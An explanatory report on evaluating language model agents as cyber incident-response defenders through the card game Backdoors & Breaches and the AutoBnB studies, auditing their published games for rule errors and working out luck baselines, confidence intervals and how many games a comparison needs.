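# Language model agents as defenders in simulated cyber incident response: what tabletop-style evaluations can and cannot show

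## Incident response and the exercises used to rehearse it

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a cyberattack. A common way to rehearse it is the tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss and decide how to respond to a described incident without touching real systems. Since about 2024, researchers have used language models in these exercises, at first to run them for human players and later also to play the defenders. Whether the resulting scores are good evidence of how an AI system would cope with a real attack depends partly on what responders do in a real incident and on what the exercises are for.

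### A ransomware incident from alert to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incidents from the many other events on a network. An event is anything observable, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event has a negative consequence. An incident threatens or damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. Much of the early work in any response is telling these apart.

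In an invented example, a clerk in a company's accounts department downloads what looks like a program for viewing invoices. The program gives an attacker control of the clerk's laptop, which the attacker uses to steal an administrator's password. Three weeks after the download, at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, the attacker uses that password to run ransomware on the company's file server. Ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them, and the attacker demands payment for the key.

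Detection starts with monitoring software, which gathers logs from many machines and searches them for suspicious patterns. It raises an alert when the server suddenly rewrites thousands of files. Nelson and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic filtering because there are too many events for people to read. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), which *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes as the focal point for detecting incidents. A triage analyst, or tier 1 analyst, confirms that the encryption is real, estimates its severity and urgency, and declares an incident if the facts meet criteria that the company set beforehand.

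An investigation analyst (tier 2) handles the analysis, reconstructing which machines and accounts the attacker used, in what order, and through what weakness. The analyst has to search beyond the server that raised the alert. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who check other machines only superficially for traces may underestimate the incident, which can then continue elsewhere unnoticed. In the invented case, the trail runs from the server to the administrator's password and from there to the clerk's laptop. Real trails can be much longer. After a ransomware attack shut down Nevada's state services in August 2025, the state's review traced the break-in as far back as May, when an employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software. AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* gives the cost of recovery as at least $1.5 million. Full restoration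 took nearly a month, during which residents could not get driving licences.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. The team cuts the server and the laptop off from the network and resets the administrator's account. But the accounts department cannot work without its server, and an analyst who misreads the logs may isolate a healthy machine while the attacker continues elsewhere. Senior leadership may need to decide whether to shut down a critical service. Responders sometimes prefer to watch an attacker to learn more, although Nelson and colleagues caution that the attacker may use the delay to compromise other systems.

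During eradication, the team deletes the malicious programs, disables the stolen accounts and closes the weakness that let the attacker in. During recovery, staff check that the backups are clean, restore the files, bring services back in order of importance and monitor them for a time. An after-action report records what happened and what the team learned.

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replace these with the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework, three for preparation (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three for the incident itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). They explain that incidents used to be fairly rare, narrow in scope and over within a day or two, but are now frequent and often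 take weeks or months to recover from, so teams should share lessons as they learn them. The older phase names are still useful for following a single incident and for reading an evaluation, because a team that has correctly identified an attack still has to contain it and recover from it.

A SOC employs other specialists besides the two analysts. Microsoft's *Understand SecOps roles*, which follows a standard from the industry consortium The Open Group, lists threat hunters, who search for attackers who triggered no alert, and detection engineers, who design and improve the alerts. Threat intelligence analysts study attackers and their methods. An incident coordinator manages communication and decisions in a crisis. Small organisations combine these jobs into a few posts. Lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and the owners of the affected systems may also have to take part, which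 is one reason organisations want everyone to practise together before an incident.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

NIST's guide to exercises is much older than the incident guidance, but Nelson and colleagues still refer readers to it. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a tabletop as an informal discussion, typically two to eight hours long, which a facilitator leads while a data collector takes notes. Planning starts at least a month ahead, or three months for a large exercise. The facilitator's guide contains the scenario, the objectives, a list of questions and a copy of the plan being rehearsed, and participants receive a version with fewer questions. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells organisers not to give its tabletop planning handbook to players.

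The scenario is a short account of a hypothetical incident. Grance and colleagues advise against much detail, because participants then spend their time dissecting the story. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists possible participants, including an incident commander, security engineers, a communications officer, a legal adviser and a senior executive. In one of its examples, the facilitator opens by announcing that nobody in the accounting department can log in and that the screens show a demand for Bitcoin. A player might then propose searching the firewall logs for unusually large outbound transfers over the past two days. The facilitator reveals any evidence the scenario places there only if someone proposes the search, so a team that never sweeps the network may never learn that the attacker has a second way back in.

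The facilitator can also introduce an inject, an unexpected event such as an email to the head of security demanding payment. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the scenario stays constant, from advanced ones, in which scripted messages change it during play. Immediately after the exercise, the facilitator holds a debrief, or "hotwash", and asks participants what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The answers go into an after-action report, and the person in charge of the plan revises it.

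### Games, functional exercises, ranges and competitions

US government exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), lists games and tabletop exercises as separate kinds of discussion-based exercise. A game has clear rules, data and procedures, and it explores the consequences of the players' decisions. Backdoors & Breaches, the card game used in much of the research on agents as defenders, fits this definition, though people commonly use it as a tabletop exercise.

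In a functional exercise, participants perform their duties in a simulated operational environment, in real or near-real time, for several hours to several days. Controllers work from a chronological list of events and the actions they expect in response. Each inject has a planned time, sender, recipient and medium. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Other staff play the outside organizations that a real response would involve, such as the police.

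A cyber range is an isolated network of working machines on which people or programs carry out attacks and defences. Defenders issue real commands and read real logs, and their mistakes affect the machines. Organisers can use a range for a functional exercise or a live competition. In a competition, a red team attacks while a blue team defends, usually for points, so the defenders face an opponent who can react to them.

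| Format | What the defenders do | What determines the response to their actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss and decide | A facilitator working from a scenario |
| Game | Choose moves under fixed rules | The rules, sometimes with a referee or dice |
| Functional exercise | Perform their duties in a simulated environment | Controllers and role-players, largely from a script |
| Exercise on a cyber range | Operate machines on an isolated network | The machines, and any attack running on them |
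| Live competition | Protect working systems, usually for points | The machines and an active red team |

### What a tabletop is for, and what scoring changes

Organisations run human tabletops mostly to rehearse a plan and find the gaps in it. Grance and colleagues list as objectives checking the plan's content, the participants' roles and the dependencies between them. Some organisations also have to satisfy a regulator. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* asks facilitators to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", and the exercise is expected to produce proposed revisions to plans and an after-action report. Hays and White count an exercise as successful even when the imaginary attacker succeeds completely, because the team has found something to fix. Whether the practice makes people better at handling real incidents is a separate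 question.

Anwar and Liu (2025), in *AgentBnB*, name five weaknesses of tabletop exercises: heavy logistics, predictable scripts, participants who have to play several roles at once, lessons that are not incorporated into later teaching, and too little of the complex interaction between legal, executive and technical teams. Hays and White add that an exercise typically costs $30,000 to $50,000 when an outside firm runs it, and that many companies hold one only once or twice a year, or less often. Both papers propose using language models to make practice cheaper and more frequent, which does not change the purpose of the exercise.

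Grance and colleagues distinguish exercises from tests. In an exercise, people validate a plan by working through it. A test uses quantifiable metrics to check that a system or component works, in conditions as close as possible to daily operations. An evaluation that scores agents in a tabletop exercise has the aim of a test, because it examines a component and produces a number, but it takes place in a discussion rather than in conditions close to daily operations.

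Some habits of good facilitation become sources of error when an exercise is used to evaluate agents. Grance and colleagues want the facilitator to keep asking questions until the group has met every objective, but this help would inflate an agent's score. If a human team misses a line of enquiry, the omission is a finding for the report, whereas agents that miss it may lose the game, and the evaluator has to work out whether poor judgement or bad luck was responsible. Improvisation suits a session with a single team, but it makes two models hard to compare over a hundred games. Fixed rules reduce this problem, which is a good reason to use a card game for this research instead of a free discussion. Even with fixed rules, agents in a simulation usually have no organisation or plan of their own, while a human team takes its lessons back to the organisation whose plan it has rehearsed.

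### Agents and shared conversations

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a role, a goal and the ability to take actions over several steps. At each step, the program sends the model its instructions and a record of everything so far, and the model replies with text. The program treats part of the reply as an action, such as a log search, performs it and adds the result to the record. In a simulated tabletop, the action may be only a remark to the team or a choice from a list of procedures.

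In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write that developments since 2020, including retrieval (searching a document collection during a task) and the use of software tools, turned static models into systems that take actions. They also warn that, because an agent keeps a persistent record, a small compromise from an attack at one step can grow into a failure of the whole run. An agent's own mistake can spread the same way. If it guesses wrong early on about how the intruder got in, the guess stays in the record and the agent reads it again at every later step.

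Several agents can share one conversation. The program keeps a common transcript and selects the next speaker, either in a fixed order or by asking a model to choose. It sends that agent the transcript and the agent's private instructions, then adds the reply to the transcript under the agent's name. All the agents may run on the same underlying model, in which case a team of five "specialists" may have no more knowledge than one of them alone. Their differences come from their instructions and from what the program shows each one. For instance, a referee needs details of the hidden attack, which the program must keep out of the shared transcript so that the defenders don't see them.

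Researchers have given language models different roles in these exercises. Hays and White have a model run the exercise for human players. Anwar and Liu's AgentBnB puts one human learner in a chat with agents that play a referee, a SOC analyst and a narrator for the attacking side, all instructed to put teaching ahead of winning. Its pilot study therefore looked at the learners, four graduate students who answered questions about the experience and took a short quiz. In AutoBnB, the earlier system that Anwar and Liu build on, agents play every role, and the share of games in which they uncover the attack measures their performance.

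### Construct validity and external validity

Two ideas from testing theory help in judging such a measure. Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability its users say it measures. A mathematics exam full of long word problems partly tests reading, so a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly may get a low mark. External validity is how well a result holds outside the setting that produced it. An accurate laboratory measurement of a car's fuel consumption on rollers may poorly predict its consumption on steep hills in winter.

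An agent could win many simulated tabletop games partly through lucky dice or familiarity with a published set of cards, which would weaken construct validity. Even if the wins did reflect sound investigative judgement, external validity would remain an open question, because a referee announces what a search has found, whereas an analyst in a SOC has to recognise it in the logs among many harmless events.

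## Setting up the game: cards, dice, referee and defenders

Backdoors & Breaches is a cooperative game about investigating a cyberattack, played with 52 cards and a 20-sided die. Two security companies, Black Hills Information Security and Active Countermeasures, created it for training. The entry *Backdoors & Breaches* in analog.games' catalogue of tabletop games dates the first deck to 2019. The publisher, Black Hills Information Security, lists student clubs, consultants, companies and government teams among the game's users on its current page, *The Original Incident Response Card Game*. AutoBnB, from December 2024, replaces all the human players with language model agents.

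### The rules of the card game

Under the rulebook, Black Hills Information Security's *Visual Guide* (2024), one player is the incident captain, who acts as referee, and the rest are defenders. The captain secretly takes one attack card from each of four piles. The "initial compromise" card describes how the attackers got in, for example by phishing. The "pivot and escalate" card describes how they reached other machines or gained more privileges. The "C2 and exfil" card describes the channel they used to control the machines (command and control) and take data out (exfiltration), and the "persistence" card describes how they kept their access. The core deck has 10, 7, 6 and 9 of these cards, respectively, which allows 3,780 different attacks.

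Each attack card has a list headed "Detection", which names the procedures that can uncover the attack. *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) reproduces the card Internal Password Spray, on which attackers use one compromised machine to try passwords against the rest of the organisation. Its list contains User and Entity Behavior Analytics (looking for accounts and machines that behave unusually), Cyber Deception (planting decoys) and SIEM Log Analysis (searching the logs that monitoring software has gathered). The defenders do not see these lists, but they do see eleven procedure cards, laid face up in two rows. The top row holds four established procedures, dealt at random, which stand for methods the team knows well and add 3 to the die roll, while the other seven procedures add nothing.

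The captain opens with a story that hints at the attack without naming any card. In the rulebook's example, staff have reported strange emails, and Sarah from sales saw a black box flash on her screen when she logged in. The defenders discuss the story, may ask the captain questions, agree on one procedure and roll. A total of 11 or more succeeds, so an ordinary procedure works half the time and an established one 65% of the time. After a success, the captain turns over a hidden card whose detection list includes the procedure, choosing one if several do. If none does, the defenders find nothing despite the successful roll. In the example, they pick Firewall Log Review, an established procedure, and roll an 8. The bonus for established procedures raises the total to 11, and the captain reveals that the attackers got in by phishing.

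The defenders win if they reveal all four attack cards within ten turns. Two other rules make planning harder. Every procedure goes into a three-turn cooldown after use, whether or not it worked, so the team cannot use the same one every turn. The captain also draws an inject card whenever the die shows 1 or 20 before modifiers, and after three failures in a row. One inject takes a procedure away from the defenders. Another, It Was a Pentest, reveals that the attack was an authorised test and ends the investigation immediately. In the rulebook's example, this card is drawn with two attack cards still hidden. An evaluator would need to decide beforehand whether such a game counts as a win.

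Whoever sets up the game also has to decide how to count the three-turn cooldown. The natural reading is that a card played on turn 1 sits out turns 2, 3 and 4 and returns on turn 5. But in Black Hills Information Security's *Backdoors & Breaches* (2026), the rulebook for a newer edition in which players attack each other, players rotate a card to track a "2-turn" cooldown, and the card returns two turns after its use. Counted that way, a card with a three-turn cooldown would return on turn 4. Under either reading, the defenders can't play the card again on turn 3.

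The *Visual Guide* describes its rules as suggestions that players may change, so an evaluator has to settle the rules in advance. The evaluator should also record which deck the agents used, because the detection lists have changed. According to Black Hills Information Security's *Backdoors & Breaches Change Log* (2021), the second version of the Kerberoasting card (an attack on passwords in Windows networks) added Cyber Deception as a detection. The first card in the log, which appears from its tools to be Phish, lost Firewall Log Review and gained SIEM Log Analysis and Server Analysis. If so, the rulebook's worked example contradicts the revised card.

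### What AutoBnB tells each agent

An AutoBnB game has one captain and five defenders, who talk in a shared group chat. The chat runs on AutoGen, a software framework for conversations among agents. Every agent uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The captain can call a tool that draws cards and rolls dice, which is sensible because a language model asked to make up a die roll may produce some numbers too often or pick one that suits the story.

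The program gives the captain, a single language model, the four hidden attack cards, the two rows of procedures and written instructions for the whole game. The captain has to write an opening scenario from the initial compromise card, announce each turn, remind the defenders which procedures are on cooldown, and ask them to choose. It then calls for a die roll, adds the modifier, checks the detection lists, counts consecutive failures and draws any inject. When the game ends, it saves a summary of events and types a keyword that stops the program.

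Under the December 2024 instructions, the captain must also give hints where appropriate and make sure the defenders have the support they need, but must not reveal details of the hidden attack unless the defenders' actions uncover them. The instructions don't define an appropriate hint. A captain could reasonably answer a question about strange emails by mentioning a link that somebody clicked, or by suggesting that the team check the mail server, which nearly chooses their next card for them.

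The 2025 conference version appears to have tightened the rules. *AutoBnB* (Liu, 2025) describes a captain that neither reveals solutions nor gives strategic advice, and it omits injects. The December 2024 version included injects, and its published example contains two. Comparing win rates across AutoBnB papers therefore requires checking which version of the game the agents played.

The defenders receive the rules, the win condition and a role such as team leader, generalist or endpoint security expert. Each role description adds an area of expertise, some preferred procedures and a communication style. The shared part of the prompt lists the four stages of an attack, but not the attack cards or which procedures detect them. To connect a clue such as a black box on Sarah's screen with a useful procedure, the defenders have to rely on what GPT-4o learned in training, which may be real knowledge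 of how intrusions leave traces or memory of the published deck.

To make comparisons between teams fairer, Liu fixed the pool of attack and procedure cards for each random seed, a number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable. Every team structure therefore faced the same set of deals. Each structure played 25 games, for a total of 150. AutoBnB-RAG later enlarged the deck to 13, 12, 7 and 14 attack cards of the four types, which allows 15,288 attacks, and added a twelfth procedure, Physical Security Review, so its win rates measure performance in a somewhat different game.

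### A victory in six turns

The December 2024 version includes one complete game, played by a team leader and four generalist members. The hidden cards were External Cloud Access, Credential Stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites), HTTP as Exfil (sending data out through ordinary web traffic) and Application Shimming (abusing a Windows compatibility feature to keep malicious code running). The established procedures were Server Analysis, Endpoint Analysis, Crisis Management and Isolation.

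| Turn | Procedure | Roll and modifier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Endpoint Analysis | 4 + 3 = 7 | Failure |
| 2 | Server Analysis | 16 + 3 = 19 | Revealed Application Shimming |
| 3 | SIEM Log Analysis | 1 + 0 = 1 | Failure; the natural 1 brought the inject Lead Handler Has a Baby |
| 4 | Isolation | 14 + 3 = 17 | Revealed HTTP as Exfil |
| 5 | User and Entity Behavior Analytics | 20 + 0 = 20 | Revealed Credential Stuffing; the natural 20 brought the inject Honeypots Deployed |
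| 6 | Memory Analysis | 15 + 0 = 15 | Revealed External Cloud Access |

The arithmetic is correct throughout, and both injects came when the rules required them. The defenders used six different procedures, so the game doesn't show whether the captain would have enforced the cooldown.

It is harder to confirm that each procedure matched the card it revealed. A Black Hills Information Security support page lists endpoint procedures and Memory Analysis as detections for what appears to be the Application Shimming card, since its tools include one called ShimGenerator. The page does not list Server Analysis, which revealed the card on turn 2. It may belong to a later deck, so the omission is only a reason for doubt. The last reveal is also odd, because Memory Analysis examines a computer's working memory and seems an unlikely way to learn that attackers came in through a cloud service.

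If the support page matches the deck in this game, Server Analysis should have found nothing on turn 2. Memory Analysis could then have revealed the shimming on turn 6, but only one card turns over at a time, so the team would have finished that turn with one card still hidden and four turns left. The team might well have won anyway, but the published record would show a faster investigation than the cards allowed. Readers couldn't tell, because the record omits the detection lists.

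### Errors in the published turn tables

AutoBnB-RAG, by Liu and Anwar, who also created AgentBnB, adds a document search after failed attempts. The paper includes four full games, all of them wins. One is a general illustration, and the other three re-create breaches reported in June 2025 at the clothing brand The North Face, the email provider Cock.li and the software project Gluestack. The four games contain 34 turns in total, enough for a small audit against the published rules.

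In 33 of those turns, the result in the table agrees with the total of roll and modifier. The exception is turn 2 of the illustrative game, where the team played User and Entity Behavior Analytics as an established procedure and rolled a 10, for a total of 13, but the table lists a failure. On turn 1 of the North Face game, a team played the same procedure with the same roll and modifier. The table lists that turn as a success, and the procedure revealed Internal Password Spray.

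The captain or the program may have forgotten to add the 3, a rule error that might have kept the defenders from revealing a card. Alternatively, the roll may have passed but the procedure matched none of the hidden cards, and whoever compiled the table wrote "No" because nothing was revealed. In that case the game was played correctly and only the report is wrong. The North Face game lends some support to this second explanation. On turn 2, SIEM Log Analysis reached a total of 15 and revealed nothing, which the table lists as a success and the text of the paper calls a failed attempt. "Success" in the paper evidently sometimes means passing the roll and sometimes means finding a card. The detection lists of the cards still hidden in the illustrative game would help to decide between the two explanations, because a match with User and Entity Behavior Analytics would point to a rule error.

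A larger problem is that, in all four games, the defenders reused a procedure only two turns after playing it, which breaks the published cooldown rule under either way of counting turns.

| Game | Procedures reused after two turns | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative game, 10 turns | Network Threat Hunting on turns 8 and 10 | Network Threat Hunting on turn 10 |
| The North Face, 8 turns | Endpoint Security Protection Analysis on turn 7, Endpoint Analysis on turn 8 | Endpoint Analysis on turn 8 |
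| Cock.li, 10 turns | Endpoint Security Protection Analysis on turn 10 | Endpoint Security Protection Analysis on turn 10 |
| Gluestack, 6 turns | Network Threat Hunting on turn 6 | Network Threat Hunting on turn 6 |

By this count, six of the 34 turns break the cooldown, including the winning move of every game. Two more, turn 6 of the illustrative game and turn 9 of the Cock.li game, reuse a card after three turns, which breaks the cooldown only under the stricter reading.

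The three wins are affected differently. In the Gluestack game, the defenders could have waited and played Network Threat Hunting again on turn 7 or 8. The North Face team could have returned to Endpoint Analysis on turn 9 or 10. Both teams would have needed another successful roll. The Cock.li team's winning card would have stayed on cooldown until turn 11, which was too late, so the team would have needed a different procedure that also detects the last attack card.

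Liu and Anwar may have dropped the cooldown rule on purpose. Their description of the gameplay covers the die roll, the modifier, the ten-turn limit and the omission of injects, but not a cooldown. However, they also write that they follow the simulation protocol of the original AutoBnB, which instructed the captain to enforce a three-turn cooldown. A single early reuse could be a slip by the captain, but reuse in all four games makes it more likely that nothing in the program enforced the rule. The paper's public code repository should show whether the program stores the turn on which each card was last used and blocks reuse that comes too soon.

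If the researchers removed the cooldown, their agents played an easier game correctly, and the paper should have described the change. Its win rates could still be compared with one another, but not with rates from games that had a cooldown. If the rule remained in the captain's instructions and the captain failed to apply it, the problem is more serious, because the captain might miss it more often for some teams than for others, perhaps when the discussion is long and the reminder is far back in the transcript. A difference in win rate between two teams could then come partly from the refereeing.

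### Should a model or a program be the referee?

Language models are better suited to facilitating exercises for people. Hays and White asked ChatGPT to moderate an exercise about an attack on a university that combined phishing with "MFA bombing", flooding a user with login requests until the user approves one. They instructed it to pause for human decisions and to play human resources and corporate communications. At the end, they asked for harsh criticism of their answers. ChatGPT criticized the delay in technical measures such as resetting passwords and suggested automatic lockouts for suspicious accounts.

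Hays and White also suggest "micro-tabletops" for one person or a small team. An engineer who manages Active Directory, Microsoft's system for accounts and permissions, might spend a short session each week on attacks against only that system. The session would start with questions from the model about which tools and versions are in use. The engineer can object if the model makes a mistake, and nobody compares the engineer's score with anyone else's. Hays and White illustrate their case with sample exchanges but do not measure how often the model makes mistakes.

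In an evaluation, the defenders may be unable to notice the captain's mistakes, and may even share them. AutoBnB's captain and defenders all run on GPT-4o, so if that model wrongly associates Server Analysis with Application Shimming, the defenders may choose Server Analysis for a bad reason and the captain may reward them for it. The score would then measure agreement between copies of one model rather than sound investigative judgement. A captain from a different model family would reduce the risk, though two models can learn the same error from similar training data.

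Ordinary code can apply the specified rules identically for every team, including rolling the die, adding the modifier, tracking the cooldown, counting turns and looking up detection lists. It can contain bugs, but they tend to be consistent, and the evaluator can find them by replaying games with known answers. Somebody first has to transcribe the cards and settle the points that the *Visual Guide* leaves to the captain. For example, when a procedure matches two hidden cards, the code needs a fixed order or a seeded random choice to decide which one to reveal, because the card that stays hidden affects how hard the rest of the game is.

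Code alone cannot answer an unexpected question, such as whether Sarah's laptop was in the office that morning. Having code run the game and a model handle the conversation is better than forbidding questions, which would remove some of the conversation that makes the game resemble a tabletop exercise. The evaluator writes and checks one opening scenario and a short fact sheet for each attack, and every team gets the same text. The model receives the fact sheet and the cards already revealed, but never the hidden cards, so it cannot leak them in a hint. If the fact sheet doesn't cover a question, the model replies that the information is unavailable.

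Liu and Anwar's software handles the cards, the dice and the progress of the game, and it has some code for checking detections. The captain relays results and writes search queries. The early reuse of procedures in their published games suggests that automating most of the rules is not enough if the captain has to remember the rest.

Some evaluators will still want a model as captain, either to study discretion or to stay close to the human game. They can run a code referee over the finished transcripts and publish how often the two disagree, separately for each team and condition. This requires a record of every turn with the procedure, the raw roll, the modifier, the procedures then on cooldown, and the hidden cards that the procedure matched. The record should also have separate columns for whether the roll passed and whether a card was revealed, which would have made the 13 in the illustrative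 game easy to classify.

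## Working out how much of a win rate is luck

A team that chooses every procedure well can still lose through bad rolls, and a team that chooses at random will sometimes win. An evaluator can estimate both effects before any agent plays, using the rules, the detection lists and basic probability. The figures below are calculations made for this report unless the text names a source.

### A ceiling for perfect choices

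An ordinary procedure succeeds on 50% of rolls, and an established one, which gets a +3 modifier, succeeds on 65%. Suppose the defenders always pick a procedure that could reveal one of the remaining cards. Each success then reveals a card, and the team wins if at least four of its ten rolls succeed.

With ordinary procedures and no modifiers, the ten rolls have 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure. One pattern has no successes, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three. The team wins with the other 848 patterns, or 83% of the time, so a team that never makes a bad choice still loses about one game in six. If each roll has a 65% chance of success, the team wins 97% of the time.

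Both figures leave out the cooldown and the injects. The cooldown doesn't lower the team's chances if all four established procedures stay useful, because the team can play them in rotation without waiting. It matters more when only one procedure detects a hidden card. If a procedure played on turn 1 returns on turn 5, the team can try it at most three times, on turns 1, 5 and 9. With no modifier, all three attempts fail one time in eight.

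Injects further lower the ceiling on the win rate, because one of the nine inject cards, It Was a Pentest, ends the game. A natural 1 or 20 triggers an inject and comes up on one roll in ten, so a ten-turn game draws one inject on average from these rolls. This gives the pentest card an 11% chance of appearing. Shorter games draw fewer injects, while runs of three failures add some. The observed frequency was similar, with 13 of 120 games ending as pentests in the first AutoBnB experiment, described in Liu's *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models* (2024).

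### A floor for random choices

A random player picks any available procedure on each turn and ignores the story. Its chance of revealing a card is the share of procedures that match a hidden card, multiplied by the chance that the roll succeeds. With four established and seven ordinary procedures, the average roll succeeds about 55% of the time. The chance of a reveal is therefore about 0.2 if four of the eleven procedures match, 0.3 if six match and 0.4 if eight match. If that chance stayed constant for ten turns, the random player would win about 12%, 35% or 62% of games.

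The detection lists determine which of these figures is closest. They also make the chance fall during the game, because each reveal removes a card, and procedures that matched only that card become useless. The 14 attack cards in Black Hills Information Security's *Green Expansion Deck v2.2* (2025), which appear to be the ones AutoBnB-RAG added to the core deck, have between one and three detections each, 31 in all. Endpoint Analysis is on eight of the lists, while Isolation, Crisis Management and Memory Analysis are on none.

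Take a game with four of these cards:

- Exploitation of Missing HSTS, in which attackers strip the encryption from a web connection
- Internal Spearphishing, in which they send deceptive emails from a compromised internal account
- Physical Medium as Exfil, in which they carry data out on a USB drive
- Service Recovery Hijacking, in which they misuse the Windows setting for what happens when a service fails

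The defenders have AutoBnB-RAG's twelve procedures. These don't include User Awareness Training, one of the three detections for Internal Spearphishing. The average roll again succeeds 55% of the time. The table follows one possible order of reveals.

| Cards still hidden | Procedures that match | Chance of a reveal per turn |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 of 12 | 32% |
| All except Missing HSTS | 4 of 12 | 18% |
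| Physical Medium and Service Recovery | 2 of 12 | 9% |
| Service Recovery only | 1 of 12 | 5% |

If the chance stayed at 32%, a random player would win 41% of games. With the falling chances, and still ignoring the cooldown, it wins about 7%. Endpoint Analysis detects both Physical Medium and Service Recovery, and the 7% assumes that the captain turns over Service Recovery first, leaving Physical Medium, which has two detections, still hidden. If the captain turns over Physical Medium first, the random player wins about 5% of games.

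The floor also depends on the version of the deck. According to the change log from Black Hills Information Security, the second version of the core deck added Cyber Deception to the detection lists of seven attack cards and Memory Analysis to three, although some other lists lost a detection. In the Cock.li and Gluestack games that Liu and Anwar published, Endpoint Security Protection Analysis revealed persistence cards that it does not detect according to the 2025 expansion lists. The agents may have played with an earlier version of those cards. Whatever the reason, a floor calculated from lists other than the referee's does not apply to the games that were played.

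### Simulating two simple players

A short program can take account of overlapping lists, falling chances and the cooldown together. For each game, it does the following:

1. It deals four attack cards and four established procedures.
2. On each turn, it lists the procedures that are not on cooldown and asks the player to choose one.
3. It rolls the die and adds any modifier. If the total is 11 or more, it looks up the hidden cards that the procedure detects and reveals one of them by a fixed rule.
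4. It stops at the fourth reveal or after the tenth turn, and records the result.

Ten thousand games are enough to estimate a win rate to within about one percentage point. The random player is one line of code that picks from the available procedures with equal probability.

A rule-based player is a more demanding comparison. It uses the contents of the whole deck, including the detection lists, but has no information about which cards the program has dealt and does not use the story. For each available procedure, it calculates the chance that at least one hidden card lists that procedure, multiplies this by the chance of a successful roll, and plays the procedure with the highest product. The roll succeeds 65% of the time for an established procedure and 50% for an ordinary one, so an established procedure is the better choice unless an ordinary one is at least 1.3 times as likely to match.

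A successful roll that reveals nothing can also give the rule-based player information, because it rules out every card the procedure detects. In a game dealt only from the 14 expansion cards, Endpoint Analysis detects four of the five persistence cards. If it succeeds and reveals nothing while the persistence card is still hidden, that card must be the fifth, Malicious Email Rules.

An agent team that scores no better than the random player has given no evidence of investigative skill. If it beats the random player but not the rule-based one, it may only know which procedures appear on many cards, which a language model could have learned from the published deck. A team that beats the rule-based player is probably using information from the opening story or the captain's answers, which is closer to what an investigator does, but the captain may be giving too much away. A third simulated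 player that sees the hidden cards would give an upper limit on the win rate that takes the cooldown into account.

Neither the 2024 AutoBnB paper nor AutoBnB-RAG reports results for a random or rule-based player, so the win rates of 24% to 36% in Liu's 2025 rerun are hard to interpret. They would be poor if a random player won 30% of the same games, and fairly good if it won 7%.

### How many games a comparison needs

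The best teams in the 2024 experiment won 14 of their 20 games. That is 70%, but another 20 games with the same agents could easily produce 11 wins or 16. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true win rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of games. With *p* as the observed win rate, *n* as the number of games and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

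(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 14 wins in 20 games, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. The team's long-run win rate might be slightly below half, or it might be at the 83% ceiling for perfect play without modifiers.

The interval also depends on which games count. One of the two teams with 14 wins had only one ordinary defeat. Two of its other games ended as pentests, and Liu classed three as invalid for reasons such as the scenario ending early. Without those five, the team won 14 of 15 games, with an interval of 70% to 99%. An evaluator who chooses between counting 20 games and 15 after seeing the results can make the same team look mediocre or excellent.

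Comparing two teams takes many more games than describing one. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For true win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of games per team is roughly

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 70% against 60%, this comes to about 353. A slightly more exact version of the formula, used for the table, gives 356.

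| True win rates | Games needed per team |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 356 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
| 70% and 40% | 42 |
| 70% and 30% | 24 |

With 20 games per team, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than 40 percentage points. Ranking several teams makes false differences more likely, because one team always comes first. If six identical teams each had a true win rate of 65% and played 20 independent games, the gap between the best and worst would average about 27 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap in the 2024 experiment.

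### Giving every team the same cards and dice

Some deals are much harder than others, and a team can look weak because it happened to get more of the hard ones. The 2024 results suggest this effect is large. Liu lists the random seed of each of the 12 ordinary defeats, and ten of them came from seeds 1, 7 and 13. If all six teams played the same 20 seeds and the seed made no difference, that much clustering would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

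The paper attributes each defeat to the team's mistakes instead. It says that three of the four teams that lost on seed 7 did so because they relied on procedures with a high modifier, and that the fourth lost because it failed to make good use of Memory Analysis, which also has a high modifier. A difficult deal or a run of low rolls would explain the defeats more simply, though all four explanations could be right. Running the random and rule-based players on seed 7 would help show how hard it was.

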